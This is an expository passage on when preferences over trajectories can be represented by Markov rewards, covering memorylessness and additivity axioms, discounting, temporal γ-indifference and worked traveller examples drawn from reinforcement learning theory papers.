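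For pasts that end in the same state, independence in both directions would give the additive or multiplicative utility of the older theory, in which the multipliers are tied to the rewards by m(t) = 1 + k·r(t) for some constant k. The 5, 2, 1, 0 traveller happens to satisfy this equation with k = 1, since her roads have rewards 2 and 0 and multipliers 3 and 1. The traveller with a multiplier of 5 for the motorway doesn't satisfy it for any k, because the motorway's reward is 0.

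### Why the best plan can ignore the past

Suppose that an agent has reached state s by the trajectory τ and is considering how to continue. If τ′ is the trajectory still to come, the expected utility of the whole is

u(τ) + m(τ)·E[u(τ′)].

The agent can no longer change u(τ) or m(τ), and m(τ) is positive, so the best continuation maximises E[u(τ′)]. By the Markov property, the probabilities of what comes next depend only on s and on how the agent acts from then on. A continuation that is best after one past ending in s is therefore best after every past ending in s.

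When the number of steps is fixed and the state includes the number remaining, we can complete the proof by working backwards. The agent finds the best action for each state at the last step, then uses those choices to find the best action for each state at the step before, and so on back to the first step. The result is a *memoryless* policy, one that depends only on the current state.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh define the utility of an endless trajectory as the limit of the utilities of its first n steps, and assume that every policy has a well-defined expected utility from every state. They then take an optimal policy for each starting state and combine the first actions of these policies into a single policy.

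The assumption about limits isn't quite enough for the proof. Suppose that an agent can wait, which earns nothing and leads to the next in an endless line of states, or stop, which earns 1 − 1/n in the nth state and ends the process. Every policy has a value, but none is optimal, because stopping one state later is always better. Joining up the first actions of optimal policies can also fail even when an optimal policy exists. Suppose instead that there is only one state, where waiting earns nothing and stopping earns 1. "Wait once, then stop" is optimal, since no policy earns more than 1, but an agent that repeats its first action forever earns 0. Stopping at once is a memoryless optimal policy, but the proof's method may not produce it.

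*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* excludes the second case with an axiom called *horizon continuity*. If an agent follows policy Π for n steps and then switches to Ω, its utility must approach that of always following Π as n grows. The one-state example violates this axiom because waiting n times and then stopping is worth 1 for every n, while waiting forever is worth 0. When the axiom holds and some policy is optimal from every state, a memoryless policy is optimal too. The agent loses nothing by using the optimal policy's opening rule for one extra step before starting the policy, so it loses nothing by using that rule for n extra steps. Horizon continuity extends this result to using the rule forever, which is a memoryless policy.

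In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) prove that every finite process in which all multipliers are below 1 has a deterministic, memoryless policy that is optimal from every starting state, so they do not have to assume that an optimal policy exists. Their proof extends to rewards with several components.

An agent whose preferences are not memoryless can do worse by ignoring the past. Suppose roadworks close one of the two roads, each with equal probability, and the traveller's utilities for the good and poor hotels are 2 and 3 after one road, and 1 and 0 after the other. If she ignores which road she took, she averages 1.5 whether she always books the good hotel, always books the poor one, or chooses at random. If she remembers, she can get 3 after one road and 1 after the other, an average of 2.

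### Terminal steps

Nothing a candidate writes after the bell rings in an exam can change the mark. A step like this is *terminal*, meaning that the agent is indifferent to what follows it. The natural multiplier for a terminal step is 0, but the original axiom forbids this because it requires t·M ≿ t·L exactly when M ≿ L. If t is terminal and L ≻ M, then t·M ≿ t·L holds, because the two are equally good, but M ≿ L does not.

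Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh avoided the difficulty in 2022 by treating termination as part of the environment. If the process ends after t, there are no futures to compare. This doesn't work in the 2025 paper, where any event can follow any other. Shakerinava and colleagues therefore split the axiom into two cases, where each event either preserves the whole ranking of futures or makes the agent indifferent among all of them. The formula is the same except that the multiplier can now be 0, which happens exactly when the event is terminal.

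For ordinary numerical utilities, a simpler axiom has the same effect: if L ≿ M, then t·L ≿ t·M. The argument in step 4 still works, except that v(B) − v(W) may be zero. If it is zero for one pair of unequally ranked futures, it is zero for all pairs. So prepending t can't cancel some preferences about the future and keep others. This result depends on continuity, which the 2025 paper drops.

The zero case also affects a theorem of Bowling and colleagues. Their axiom, temporal γ-indifference, requires a step t to scale every preference between futures by a factor γ(t), and they claim it is equivalent to memorylessness when γ(t) can be any nonnegative number. But when γ(t) = 0, a terminal step satisfies their axiom and violates the original memorylessness axiom. Their proof assumes that γ(t) is positive, and the equivalence is correct in that case. It also holds at zero if the 2025 version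 of memorylessness replaces the original.

### Dynamic consistency

*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* reached nearly the same formula in 2019 by ranking prospects instead of trajectories. A *prospect* is a starting state together with the policy followed from it, with all chance still unresolved. The main axiom is *dynamic consistency*: the agent prefers "take action a in state s, then follow Π" to "take a in s, then follow Ω" exactly when it prefers Π to Ω from the distribution of states to which a leads. Today's ranking of tomorrow's plans must match tomorrow's ranking. The two rankings again have utilities that differ by a positive affine map, so

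U(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a)·E[U(s′, Π)],

where aΠ means taking a and then following Π.

The 2019 condition is stricter in one respect, because the multiplier Γ(s, a) can't depend on the random next state s′, whereas m(t) can. Suppose a road leads to a northern or a southern town with equal probability, with a multiplier of 1 if it leads north and 3 if it leads south. Policy Π is worth 2 in the northern town and 0 in the southern town, while policy Ω is worth 0 in the northern town and 1 in the southern town. For an agent that starts in one of the towns at random, Π is better, by 1 to 0.5. For an agent that arrives by the road, Π contributes ½ × 1 × 2 = 1 and Ω contributes ½ × 3 × 1 = 1.5, so Ω is better. The agent therefore violates dynamic consistency as the 2019 paper states it. But it satisfies memorylessness, which compares only futures from the same state, because its ranking within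 each town is the same whether or not it arrived by the road.

A person's later choices can agree with her plans even if her preferences are not memoryless. Suppose a traveller wants one treat per trip. At home she plans to book the poor hotel if she takes the scenic road and the good one if she takes the motorway, and in town she does so. Haskell's statement of dynamic consistency allows this. It requires that if one plan is at least as good as another after every possible next state, given everything that has happened up to then, it is also at least as good now. Memorylessness also requires that her ranking in town, after the drive, match the one she would have if she had started there.

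In the 2019 framework, memorylessness is a separate assumption called *Markov preference*, under which preferences over prospects don't depend on the time or the history. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, observes that this assumption is easy to miss because it is built into the notation. Writing a prospect as a state and a policy already leaves out how the agent reached that state.

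The 2019 paper offers four defences of Markov preference. The first is to consider only the first moment, when there is no history, but dynamic consistency also requires considering the next moment. The second is that the standard objectives of reinforcement learning imply Markov preference, but the question is whether those objectives are adequate. The third is that many artificial agents can respond only to their current input, but this describes their design, not what their designers want. The fourth is to put the relevant history into the state, which means the original state was not enough.

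Prospects and trajectories both have drawbacks as objects of preference. Pitis doubts that preferences over trajectories obey the VNM axioms without further assumptions, because people also care about what could have happened. If a driver overtakes on a blind bend and gets home safely, it is unclear whether to judge the trip by the outcome or by the risk. A prospect includes the risk, but an agent only ever chooses between prospects that start from its current state, so comparing prospects from different states requires an imagined choice before the agent knows where it will start. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add that trajectories are simpler objects, and that their theorem needs only one axiom beyond VNM, while the 2019 approach needs two plus the Markov assumption.

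### Does a Markov world call for Markov preferences?

Memorylessness is a condition on preferences, so it doesn't follow from the Markov property, which concerns only probabilities. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh motivate it by analogy. In a Markov world, the present state contains everything relevant to predicting the future, so it seems reasonable that it should also contain everything needed to compare futures. But an agent can still have reason to choose differently after two pasts that give every future event the same chances.

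Promises are one example. Suppose a man promised a dying friend, without witnesses, that he would give $1,000 to her favourite charity, and nobody else will ever know. Compare him with a man who has the same money and options but made no promise. Many people would say that the first man has a reason to give that the second lacks, even if the predicted consequences are the same. One could count his memory of the promise as part of the present state, but he would still have made the promise if he forgot it, and someone who cares about keeping promises would want to be reminded.

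Fairness is a clearer test because it directly contradicts memorylessness. In *Remembering to Be Fair*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023) consider a policy for handing out doughnuts to children, who eat them almost at once, so the only visible change is the number left. Suppose that two doughnuts remain for two children, A and B. Fairness favours giving the second doughnut to whichever child didn't get the first. Memorylessness would require the same ranking of "give to A" and "give to B" with one doughnut left, whoever got the first. No choice of rewards and positive multipliers can therefore express the fair ranking if the state omits who has eaten.

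Sometimes even the final totals are not enough to judge whether an allocation is fair. Alamdari and colleagues compare two ways of delivering 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries over four months. Either one country receives 20,000 a month for two months and then the other does, or each receives 10,000 every month. Both plans give each country 40,000 doses, but the second may seem fairer because neither country has to wait for protection. In practice, COVAX, the international programme for sharing COVID-19 vaccines, wanted participating countries to progress at the same rate, and its allocation algorithm took past deliveries as an input.

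A defender of the axiom can answer that a good description of the state would include the promise or the number of doughnuts each child has had. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest adding information from the past when preferences are not Markov, and *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) does this for fairness, using a record in which older events gradually fade. Memorylessness is then much easier to accept, but the defender has given up the argument from the Markov world. The number of doughnuts each child has had does not affect the probabilities of what happens next, so a state built only for prediction would leave it out. The designer has to know which parts of the past matter to the agent before deciding what the state should contain.

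## Additivity: what a plain sum of rewards requires

Memorylessness does not guarantee a plain sum of rewards, although Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh remark that one might expect a Markov condition on preferences to do so. Memorylessness gives each transition a multiplier as well as a reward, while a plain sum has only the reward. For example, the traveller with utilities 5, 2, 1 and 0 is memoryless, but a better hotel is worth three times as much to her after the scenic road as after the motorway. Excluding preferences like hers requires a stronger axiom.

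### The axiom

Let τ₁ and τ₂ be trajectories that end in the same state s, let L and M be lotteries over trajectories that start from s, let N and K be any lotteries at all, and let p be any probability. *Additivity* requires that

p(τ₁·L) + (1 − p)N ≿ p(τ₁·M) + (1 − p)K

exactly when

p(τ₂·L) + (1 − p)N ≿ p(τ₂·M) + (1 − p)K.

Each of these lotteries has two branches. On the first, the agent has a past, τ₁ or τ₂, and then faces L or M. On the second, it gets N or K, which may be unrelated to that past. Replacing τ₁ with τ₂ on the first branch must not change the ranking.

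Memorylessness follows immediately. If p = 1, N and K drop out, and if τ₂ is the empty trajectory at s, what remains is that τ₁·L ≿ τ₁·M exactly when L ≿ M. The extra strength of additivity comes from allowing N and K to differ. In terms of utility, the agent prefers the left-hand lottery in the first comparison, or is indifferent, exactly when

p[u(τ₁·L) − u(τ₁·M)] ≥ (1 − p)[u(K) − u(N)].

We can measure how much better L is than M after the past τ₁ by varying N, K and p, and the axiom requires the same result after τ₂. Memorylessness means that a shared past doesn't change the order of the possible futures, and additivity means that it also doesn't change how much better one is than another.

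The 5, 2, 1, 0 traveller's preferences do not meet this condition. She prefers an even chance of scenic-good and motorway-poor, worth 2.5, to scenic-poor for certain, worth 2. The certain outcome can be treated as a lottery with scenic-poor on both branches. If the motorway replaces the scenic road on the first branch of each lottery, her preference reverses. She now prefers an even chance of motorway-poor and scenic-poor, worth 1, to an even chance of motorway-good and motorway-poor, worth 0.5.

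### Why every multiplier is 1

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that a ranking satisfies the VNM axioms and additivity if and only if it has an expected utility with u(ε) = 0 and

u(t·τ) = r(t) + u(τ)

for every transition t and every trajectory τ that can follow it.

Since additivity implies memorylessness, the earlier theorem already gives u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ), and it remains to show that m(t) = 1. If the agent is indifferent among all the futures after t, any positive multiplier fits, so we can choose 1. Otherwise some future τ has u(τ) ≠ 0. The agent is certainly indifferent between

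½τ + ½ε and ½ε + ½τ,

because they are the same lottery written in two orders. The first branch is τ on one side and ε on the other, and both start where t ends. So additivity lets us replace the empty past on that branch by t, which gives

½(t·τ) + ½ε ~ ½t + ½τ.

Taking expected utilities and doubling them, r(t) + m(t)u(τ) = r(t) + u(τ). Therefore m(t)u(τ) = u(τ), and m(t) = 1.

The proof could be shorter because it doesn't need the multipliers. The last indifference directly gives u(t·τ) = u(t) + u(τ), which is the formula with r(t) = u(t).

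Conversely, suppose utility is a plain sum. Then replacing τ₁ with τ₂ on a branch of probability p adds p[u(τ₂) − u(τ₁)] to the expected utility of both lotteries, so their order can't change.

The rewards are unique up to a positive scale factor. Unlike VNM utilities in general, they have a fixed zero, because the empty trajectory has a total reward of zero. If the scenic drive has reward 2 and a night in the good hotel has reward 1, then an even chance of the drive or nothing is exactly as good as the night in the hotel, and multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change that.

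### The exchange test

In an appendix, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give a condition that is much easier to grasp, which they credit to R. F. Meyer's work of 1976 on preferences over time. For all trajectories τ₁ and τ₂ that end in s, and all trajectories τ₃ and τ₄ that start from s,

½(τ₁·τ₃) + ½(τ₂·τ₄) ~ ½(τ₁·τ₄) + ½(τ₂·τ₃).

Both lotteries give each past and each future a probability of one half. They differ only in which past goes with which future.

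This is Fishburn's comparison of even-chance gambles, applied at the state where past and future meet. Trajectories don't form a product set, but at each state every past that leads there can be combined with every future that starts there, so no combinations are missing. The earlier example of three roads and three hotels, where even-chance gambles couldn't detect a violation, is also not a problem if the roads lead to three different towns. Booking hotel A from one town is then a different transition from booking it from another, and a Markov reward can assign them different values.

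Given the VNM axioms, the exchange condition alone can replace additivity, though Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh propose using it together with memorylessness. If τ₂ and τ₄ are both the empty trajectory at s, the condition becomes u(τ₁·τ₃) + u(ε) = u(τ₁) + u(τ₃). Since u(ε) = 0, utility is a sum.

For the traveller, the test compares an even chance of scenic-good and motorway-poor with an even chance of scenic-poor and motorway-good. The four sets of preferences from the start of the report give these expected utilities:

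| Preferences | Scenic-good or motorway-poor | Scenic-poor or motorway-good |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Memoryless only | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| History-dependent | 1 | 2 |
| Path-oblivious | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The additive traveller doesn't mind whether the good road and the good hotel come on the same trip or on different trips. The memoryless traveller prefers them on the same trip, and the history-dependent traveller, who likes to have one good thing per trip, prefers them on different trips.

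She could face this choice if roadworks were going to close one of the two roads, each with equal probability, and she had a voucher for the good hotel. Before leaving home, she would have to decide whether the voucher would be valid if she arrived by the scenic road or by the motorway. An additive traveller would be indifferent, but the memoryless traveller should attach the voucher to the scenic road, which raises her expected utility by 1.

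The parts must be independent in what the agent wants, however closely they are linked in the world. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* makes the same point about choosing a flat. Location and cost can have independent value even though they may be strongly correlated. Location and a short commute don't have independent value, and someone who has already counted a flat's good location in its favour shouldn't also count the short commute. A designer who rewards a robot both for tidying a room and for the room's being tidy may be double-counting in the same way.

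Economists describe departures from the exchange condition in terms of correlation. *Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (2023) defines correlation aversion as a dislike of adding correlation between periods to a lottery that draws each period's outcome independently. For the traveller, the independent lottery gives each of the four trips a probability of one quarter. The additive traveller values it at 1.5, the same as the other two lotteries. The memoryless traveller likes correlation, valuing the independent lottery at 2 and preferring the correlated one, worth 2.5.

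The same work shows that more correlation also brings more information, because an early outcome reveals something about later ones. Somebody who dislikes correlation but likes early news therefore faces a trade-off. Keeney and Raiffa (1993), in *Preferences over Time*, list the time at which uncertainty resolves as one of two important influences on such preferences. The VNM framework, even without additivity, treats two lotteries with the same probabilities over trajectories as the same lottery, so neither an additive nor a merely memoryless utility gives early news any value of its own.

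### Indifference to which future waits

Bowling and colleagues arrive at the plain sum by way of the sizes of preferences. An agent that prefers A to B by exactly as much as it prefers C to D has u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D). Rearranged, this says that it is indifferent between ½A + ½D and ½B + ½C, so a statement about sizes becomes a choice between two coin flips. Temporal γ-indifference is a comparison of this kind, and with γ(t) = 1 it reads

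½(t·A) + ½B ~ ½(t·B) + ½A.

Suppose that t is an hour in a waiting room, A is a concert and B is an ordinary evening at home. The agent will get A or B with equal probability, and must choose in advance whether the hour would come before A or before B. Either choice gives it an even chance of waiting, and an agent that satisfies this condition is indifferent between them, however much better the concert is. An agent with a discount factor below 1 would prefer to put the hour before the ordinary evening.

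Additivity gives this condition in one step. The agent is indifferent between ½A + ½B and ½B + ½A, and putting t in front of the first branch on each side gives the formula. Bowling and colleagues also state the equivalence, but their printed proof of this direction stops at memorylessness, which guarantees that a positive γ(t) exists but not that it equals 1. The step above, which Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh use in their proof, fills the gap. For the opposite direction, setting B = ε gives u(t·A) = u(t) + u(A).

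A special case makes a handy test for any step that the agent can repeat. If A is t itself and B is the empty trajectory, the condition becomes

½(t·t) + ½ε ~ t.

A coin flip between doing something twice and not doing it at all must be exactly as good as doing it once. The algorithm that Bowling and colleagues give for constructing rewards relies on the same idea. It ranks each step alone, each step done twice in a row, and the empty history, and then sets γ(t) = u(t·t)/u(t) − 1. This equals 1 when the repeated step is worth twice the single one. (The formula breaks down for a step with utility 0.)

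### Preferences that no plain sum can express

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning (2023)* notes that, by theorems of this kind, an objective that Markov rewards can't express must violate at least one of the axioms. If the agent satisfies the VNM axioms, the violated axiom is the exchange condition. Each example below has two stages, and the second starts in the same state whatever happened in the first, just as both roads leave the traveller in town.

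The simplest case where a plain sum fails is when stages complement each other. Suppose a film is shown in two parts on consecutive evenings. For one viewer, seeing both parts is worth 4, seeing either part alone is worth 1, and seeing neither is worth 0. A coin flip between both parts and neither is then worth 2, while a coin flip between part one alone and part two alone is worth 1. In a plain sum, seeing both parts would have to be worth 2, which would make the two coin flips equal in value.

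A taste for variety violates additivity in the opposite direction. Suppose a tourist with two days in a city wants to spend one at the museum and one at the beach, in either order. A trip with one of each is worth 1 and a trip with two days of the same is worth 0, so a coin flip between museum-museum and beach-beach is worth 0, while a coin flip between the two mixed trips is worth 1. Bowling and colleagues discuss a case with the same structure, taken from Abel and colleagues, in which the acceptable policies are those that choose different actions in two states. No discount factor makes such preferences additive. They also violate memorylessness, because the better choice for the second day depends on where the tourist spent the first. A milder taste for variety violates only additivity. If the first museum day is worth 3, a second one 2, and any beach day 1, then the museum is always the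 better choice for the second day, but the two coin flips still differ in value, at 3.5 and 4.

A good outcome can also matter more because it makes up for an earlier loss. Suppose a farmer can't store grain or save money. Two failed harvests are worth 0 to the family, one good harvest in either year is worth 3, and two are worth 4. A good second harvest therefore adds 3 after a failure but only 1 after a success. Harvey (1986), in *Utility Functions for Infinite-Period Planning*, describes this attitude as an aversion to "catastrophe", the chance that both periods go badly, and proposes a test for it. The test uses two mixed outcomes that are equally good, such as a failure followed by a success and a success followed by a failure. A coin flip between them is as good as having either one for certain, so the farmer need only compare one good harvest for certain, worth 3, with an even chance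 of two or none, worth 2. This comparison is easier than a choice between two gambles.

Finally, an outcome can change the value of the steps that led to it. Suppose a climber reaches the high camp by a hard route or an easy one, then either gets to the summit or turns back. With the summit, the hard route is worth 6 and the easy route 3. If the climber turns back, the hard route is worth −1 and the easy route 0. Compared with the easy route, the hard route therefore adds 3 when the climber reaches the summit and subtracts 1 when the climber turns back. A plain sum must use the same difference in both cases, so it gets at least one of them wrong. These values fail the exchange test because (6 + 0)/2 = 3, while (−1 + 3)/2 = 1.

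The viewer, the farmer and the climber all have memoryless preferences, because each has the same preference about the second stage whatever happened in the first. An affine-reward utility can represent all three. For instance, if the summit is worth 3 on its own and turning back is worth 0, the climber's hard route has reward −1 and multiplier 7/3. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh left it to future work to identify important practical problems where preferences are memoryless but not additive. Problems whose stages reinforce or partly replace one another seem a good place to look.

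### Empty trajectories and starting states

One of the theorem's easily overlooked premises, which Bowling and colleagues share, is that all empty trajectories count as a single outcome. Doing nothing at home is then exactly as good as doing nothing in the good hotel, though someone might reasonably object that being in the hotel is better.

It turns out not to matter much. Let c(s) be the utility of the empty trajectory at state s, and allow it to vary from state to state. If t leads from s to s′, the argument used in the proof now gives

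u(t·τ) = u(t) + u(τ) − c(s′).

Define the reward of each transition as its utility minus that of the empty trajectory where it starts, so that r(t) = u(t) − c(s). For two steps that pass through states s₀, s₁ and s₂, we get u(t₁·t₂) = u(t₁) + u(t₂) − c(s₁) = c(s₀) + r(t₁) + r(t₂). The intermediate terms cancel in the same way for longer trajectories, and

u(t₁·…·tₙ) = c(s₀) + r(t₁) + … + r(tₙ).

Without the premise, the sum has one extra term for the starting state, however long the trajectory is. An agent can't choose where it starts, so the term never affects its decisions.

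A more troubling premise is that the agent can rank lotteries whose trajectories start in different states. Completeness requires the traveller to compare the scenic drive, which starts at home, with a night in the poor hotel, which starts in town. Nobody chooses between these, since a person at home can't skip the journey and a person in town has already made it, so it is hard to say what behaviour would reveal such a preference.

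The proof requires a slightly less strange comparison, between ½(t·τ) + ½ε and ½t + ½τ. Under both lotteries, the agent is equally likely to start before or after the step t. An agent could face that choice if it had to commit to a plan before a coin flip determined where it would start. But this situation is still hypothetical for most agents, so it would be better not to base a theory of rewards on it.

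The exchange condition makes it possible to avoid the premise altogether. Consider only trips that start from home. A step t taken after a past τ adds u(τ·t) − u(τ), which in general may depend on the whole of τ. Now let τ₁ and τ₂ be two ways of getting from home to the state where t begins. With τ₃ = t and τ₄ = ε, the exchange condition is

½(τ₁·t) + ½τ₂ ~ ½τ₁ + ½(τ₂·t),

and so u(τ₁·t) − u(τ₁) = u(τ₂·t) − u(τ₂). The step adds the same amount after both pasts, and that amount is its Markov reward. Every trajectory in the comparison starts from home. For an agent with a fixed starting state, then, the VNM axioms for trips from that state and this one-step version of the exchange condition are all that a plain sum requires.

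Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that if a ranking satisfies their axioms, preferences over lotteries that start from one state s₀ determine all preferences over trajectories reachable from it. The utility of a trajectory τ that starts elsewhere is u(τ′·τ) − u(τ′), where τ′ is any trajectory from s₀ to the state where τ starts. Their result assumes that preferences across starting states exist and obey the axioms, while the argument from the exchange condition doesn't require such preferences to exist.

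Both arguments need a ranking of unfinished trips. Suppose the additive traveller ranks only her four complete trips, with utilities 3, 2, 1 and 0. Rewards of 2 for the scenic road, 0 for the motorway, 1 for the good hotel and 0 for the poor one add up correctly. So do 1, −1, 2 and 1, where 1 has been moved from each road to each hotel. Her choices among complete trips, certain or risky, would be the same under both sets of rewards, although the sets aren't multiples of each other. The uniqueness of r depends on her also ranking trips that end after the drive, without a hotel night.

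This matters for *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a program infers rewards from an agent's behaviour. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh warn that the inferred rewards may represent the agent badly unless its preferences are additive. Even when they are, observing only finished trips would not determine how much of the value belongs to the road and how much to the hotel.

### Can the agent improve each part separately?

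Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh concede that their axiom is "somewhat difficult to interpret" and suggest understanding it through one of its consequences. If some parts of a trajectory are fixed and others are open, an additive agent can optimise each open part separately and ignore the fixed ones. They think this might be easy to check for a given task, but note in a footnote that passing the check isn't sufficient for additivity.

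When u(τ₁·τ₂·τ₃) = u(τ₁) + u(τ₂) + u(τ₃), the best middle section between two fixed states is the one with the highest utility of its own, whatever comes before and after. If the end points are not fixed, choosing each section separately can give a worse total. Suppose that the scenic road has reward 2 and leads to a village whose best hotel is worth 1, while the motorway has reward 0 and leads to a city whose best hotel is worth 5. A traveller who chose the road by its reward alone would take the scenic one and end up with 3 instead of 5. Utility is additive in this example, but the choices still depend on each other because the road determines which hotels are available.

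The footnote deserves more prominence than it gets, because the memoryless traveller passes the check. With utilities of 5, 2, 1 and 0, the scenic road is better whichever hotel follows (5 against 1, or 2 against 0), and the good hotel is better after either road (5 against 2, or 1 against 0). She can therefore choose the road and the hotel independently and still get the best trip. Replacing both halves of a trajectory with better ones also improves the whole for her, which is another consequence that Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh derive.

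Extending the check to gambles over one stage at a time also fails to show that her utilities aren't additive. Adding 1 to them gives 6, 3, 2 and 1, and each of these is a factor for the road (3 or 1) times a factor for the hotel (2 or 1). She therefore has the multiplicative utility of the older theory, and each stage is utility independent of the other.

Her preferences are not additive, but this affects her choices only when chance links the two stages, as with the voucher. Without chance, she would behave like the additive traveller because both rank the four trips in the same order. A designer could then safely give her the rewards 2, 0, 1 and 0. With the voucher, those rewards would make her indifferent to a decision she cares about.

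Checking whether the parts of a task can be optimised separately can therefore rule out additivity, but does little to establish it. If the best way to do one part depends on how another part went, even when the agent is in the same state, a plain sum of rewards can't represent the preferences. Even if there is no such dependence, the designer still has to check whether each step adds the same amount whatever happened before it, which requires looking at preferences between coin flips over trajectories.

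## Discounting, and sums over an endless future

Most reinforcement learning methods maximise a discounted return. A discounted return adds up rewards, yet it violates the additivity axiom. The word "additive" covers three formulas:

- an *undiscounted sum*, r(t₁) + r(t₂) + r(t₃) + …, gives every step its full reward;
- a *discounted sum*, r(t₁) + γr(t₂) + γ²r(t₃) + …, has one reward function but shrinks later rewards;
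- a *time-varying sum*, r₁(t₁) + r₂(t₂) + r₃(t₃) + …, can use a different reward function at each step.

The time-varying sum includes the other two as special cases. It resembles the additive utility of the older theory, in which each part of an outcome had its own function. It also arises when an agent adds up objectives with different discount rates. The additivity axiom permits only the undiscounted sum.

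### Pasts of different lengths

If an agent discounts by γ, a past τ of n steps followed by a lottery L has utility u(τ) + γⁿu(L). The past therefore multiplies the difference between two futures by γⁿ. Replacing a past with another of the same length can't change a ranking, but pasts of different lengths multiply the difference by different amounts, which violates additivity.

Suppose the traveller discounts by 1/2 per step, the motorway takes one step, and the scenic road takes two because it passes through a village. The good hotel has reward 1 and the poor one 0. Valued from the start of the trip, the good hotel adds 1/2 if she takes the motorway but only 1/4 if she takes the scenic road. If roadworks will close one of the two roads, with equal probability, she should make her hotel voucher valid for the motorway. This is worth 1/2 × 1/2 − 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 more to her than making it valid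 for the scenic road. An additive traveller would be indifferent, and so would this one if both roads took one step.

The exchange condition, restricted to pasts of equal length, is exactly what a sum with time-varying rewards requires. For trips from a fixed starting state, the argument of the previous section implies that a step t must add the same amount after every n-step past that leads to it. We call that amount rₙ₊₁(t), and the utility of a trip is the sum of these amounts over its steps. So far, the reward function at one step need not be related to the reward function at the next.

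Under *hyperbolic discounting*, delaying two rewards by the same number of steps can reverse an agent's preference between them. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) illustrates this kind of discounting with a version in which a reward that arrives after n steps has weight 1/(1 + n). One more step of delay halves the value of an immediate reward, but a reward already nine steps away keeps 10/11 of its value. Consider a choice between $1 after n steps and $1.10 after n + 1 steps. At n = 0 the agent takes the dollar, since the larger sum is worth only $0.55. At n = 9 the two options have equal value, and from n = 10 the agent prefers to wait for the larger sum. Under a constant discount factor, the choice would be the same for every n.

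A shared past of ten uneventful steps reverses the ranking of the two futures, so hyperbolic preferences violate memorylessness as well as additivity. An agent can still act on them consistently if it measures every delay from the starting date, but then its best policy depends on the time as well as the state. If it instead measures delays from the current step, it will plan to wait for the $1.10 but take the dollar once it is available. Moghimi and colleagues criticise an earlier hyperbolic learning method for using the same policy at all times. Their time-dependent version earned higher returns, including on Atari games.

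### Discounting as a chance of stopping

An agent can behave as if it discounted the future while its preferences remain additive. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note in a footnote that changing the termination probabilities is enough. If the original process continues after a step with probability q, the new one continues with probability γq. The agent's chance of reaching the nth step is then γⁿ⁻¹ times what it was, so the expected undiscounted total in the new process equals the expected discounted total in the old one. For example, if each step has reward 1 and the process continues with probability 0.9, the expected total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

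The two agents make the same choices for different reasons. The discounting agent cares less about a concert if it has to wait an hour for it, even if the concert is certain to take place. The additive agent hurries only because the concert might never happen. Discounting therefore conflicts with additivity only when γ describes what the agent wants rather than a risk in the world.

The chance of stopping may also be unknown. Suppose an agent thinks a process is equally likely to be one that continues with probability 1/2 at each step or one that never stops. The chances that the process survives one, two and three steps are then 3/4, 5/8 and 9/16. The chance of surviving the next step, given survival so far, rises from 3/4 to 5/6 to 9/10, as with hyperbolic weights. But this agent never abandons its plans, because each step survived is evidence that the process never stops, and the agent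 expected from the start to become more patient if the process continued.

### Temporal γ-indifference

Both kinds of factor, the agent's own and the chance of continuing, can vary from step to step. Bowling and colleagues turn this idea into an axiom. They want to say, using only preferences, that the agent prefers t·A to t·B by γ(t) times as much as it prefers A to B. In terms of utility,

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)].

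Moving the negative terms to the other side gives

u(t·A) + γ(t)u(B) = u(t·B) + γ(t)u(A).

The weights on each side are 1 and γ(t). Dividing by 1 + γ(t) makes them add up to 1, so they can serve as probabilities, and each side becomes the expected utility of a lottery. *Temporal γ-indifference* requires the agent to be indifferent between these lotteries for every step t and all lotteries A and B:

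p(t·A) + (1 − p)B ~ p(t·B) + (1 − p)A, where p = 1/(1 + γ(t)).

With γ(t) = 1, this is the earlier choice about whether an hour in a waiting room should come before a concert or before an evening at home. With γ(t) = 1/2, the probabilities become 2/3 and 1/3. Suppose the concert is worth 10, the evening 4 and the hour −1. The hour followed by the concert is worth −1 + 1/2 × 10 = 4, and the hour followed by the evening is worth −1 + 1/2 × 4 = 1. The first lottery gives the hour and then the concert with probability 2/3, and the evening alone with probability 1/3, so it is worth 2/3 × 4 + 1/3 × 4 = 4. The second gives the hour and then the evening with probability 2/3, and the concert alone with probability 1/3, so it is also worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 10 = 4.

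The *Markov reward theorem* states that a ranking satisfies the VNM axioms and temporal γ-indifference, for a given γ with values from 0 to 1, if and only if it has an expected utility with u(ε) = 0 and

u(t·τ) = r(t) + γ(t)u(τ).

To prove that the axioms imply the formula, take A = τ and B = ε. The utility form of the axiom becomes u(t·τ) + γ(t)u(ε) = u(t) + γ(t)u(τ). Since u(ε) = 0, setting r(t) = u(t) gives the result. For the converse, the formula implies that u(t·τ) − γ(t)u(τ) equals r(t) for every τ. This difference is therefore the same for any two futures A and B, and taking expectations extends the result to lotteries. Setting the two expressions equal and dividing by 1 + γ(t) gives the axiom.

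This is the affine recursion again, with γ(t) as the multiplier. The proof is much shorter than the one from memorylessness because the axiom already contains the factor that has to be derived there. That also makes the axiom less persuasive as a principle of rationality, since it is hard to see why anyone would accept it for one particular γ without already having the formula in mind. Its advantage is that γ identifies the objective. If γ(t) is 1 everywhere, the agent maximises an undiscounted total, and if it is a constant below 1, a discounted one. If it is 0 at the last step of each episode, later episodes don't count. An ordinary discounted task with episodes therefore needs two values of γ, a positive constant and zero.

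Requiring factors to be at most 1 excludes some memoryless preferences, such as those of the traveller whose scenic road had a multiplier of 3.

### Recovering rewards and factors from choices

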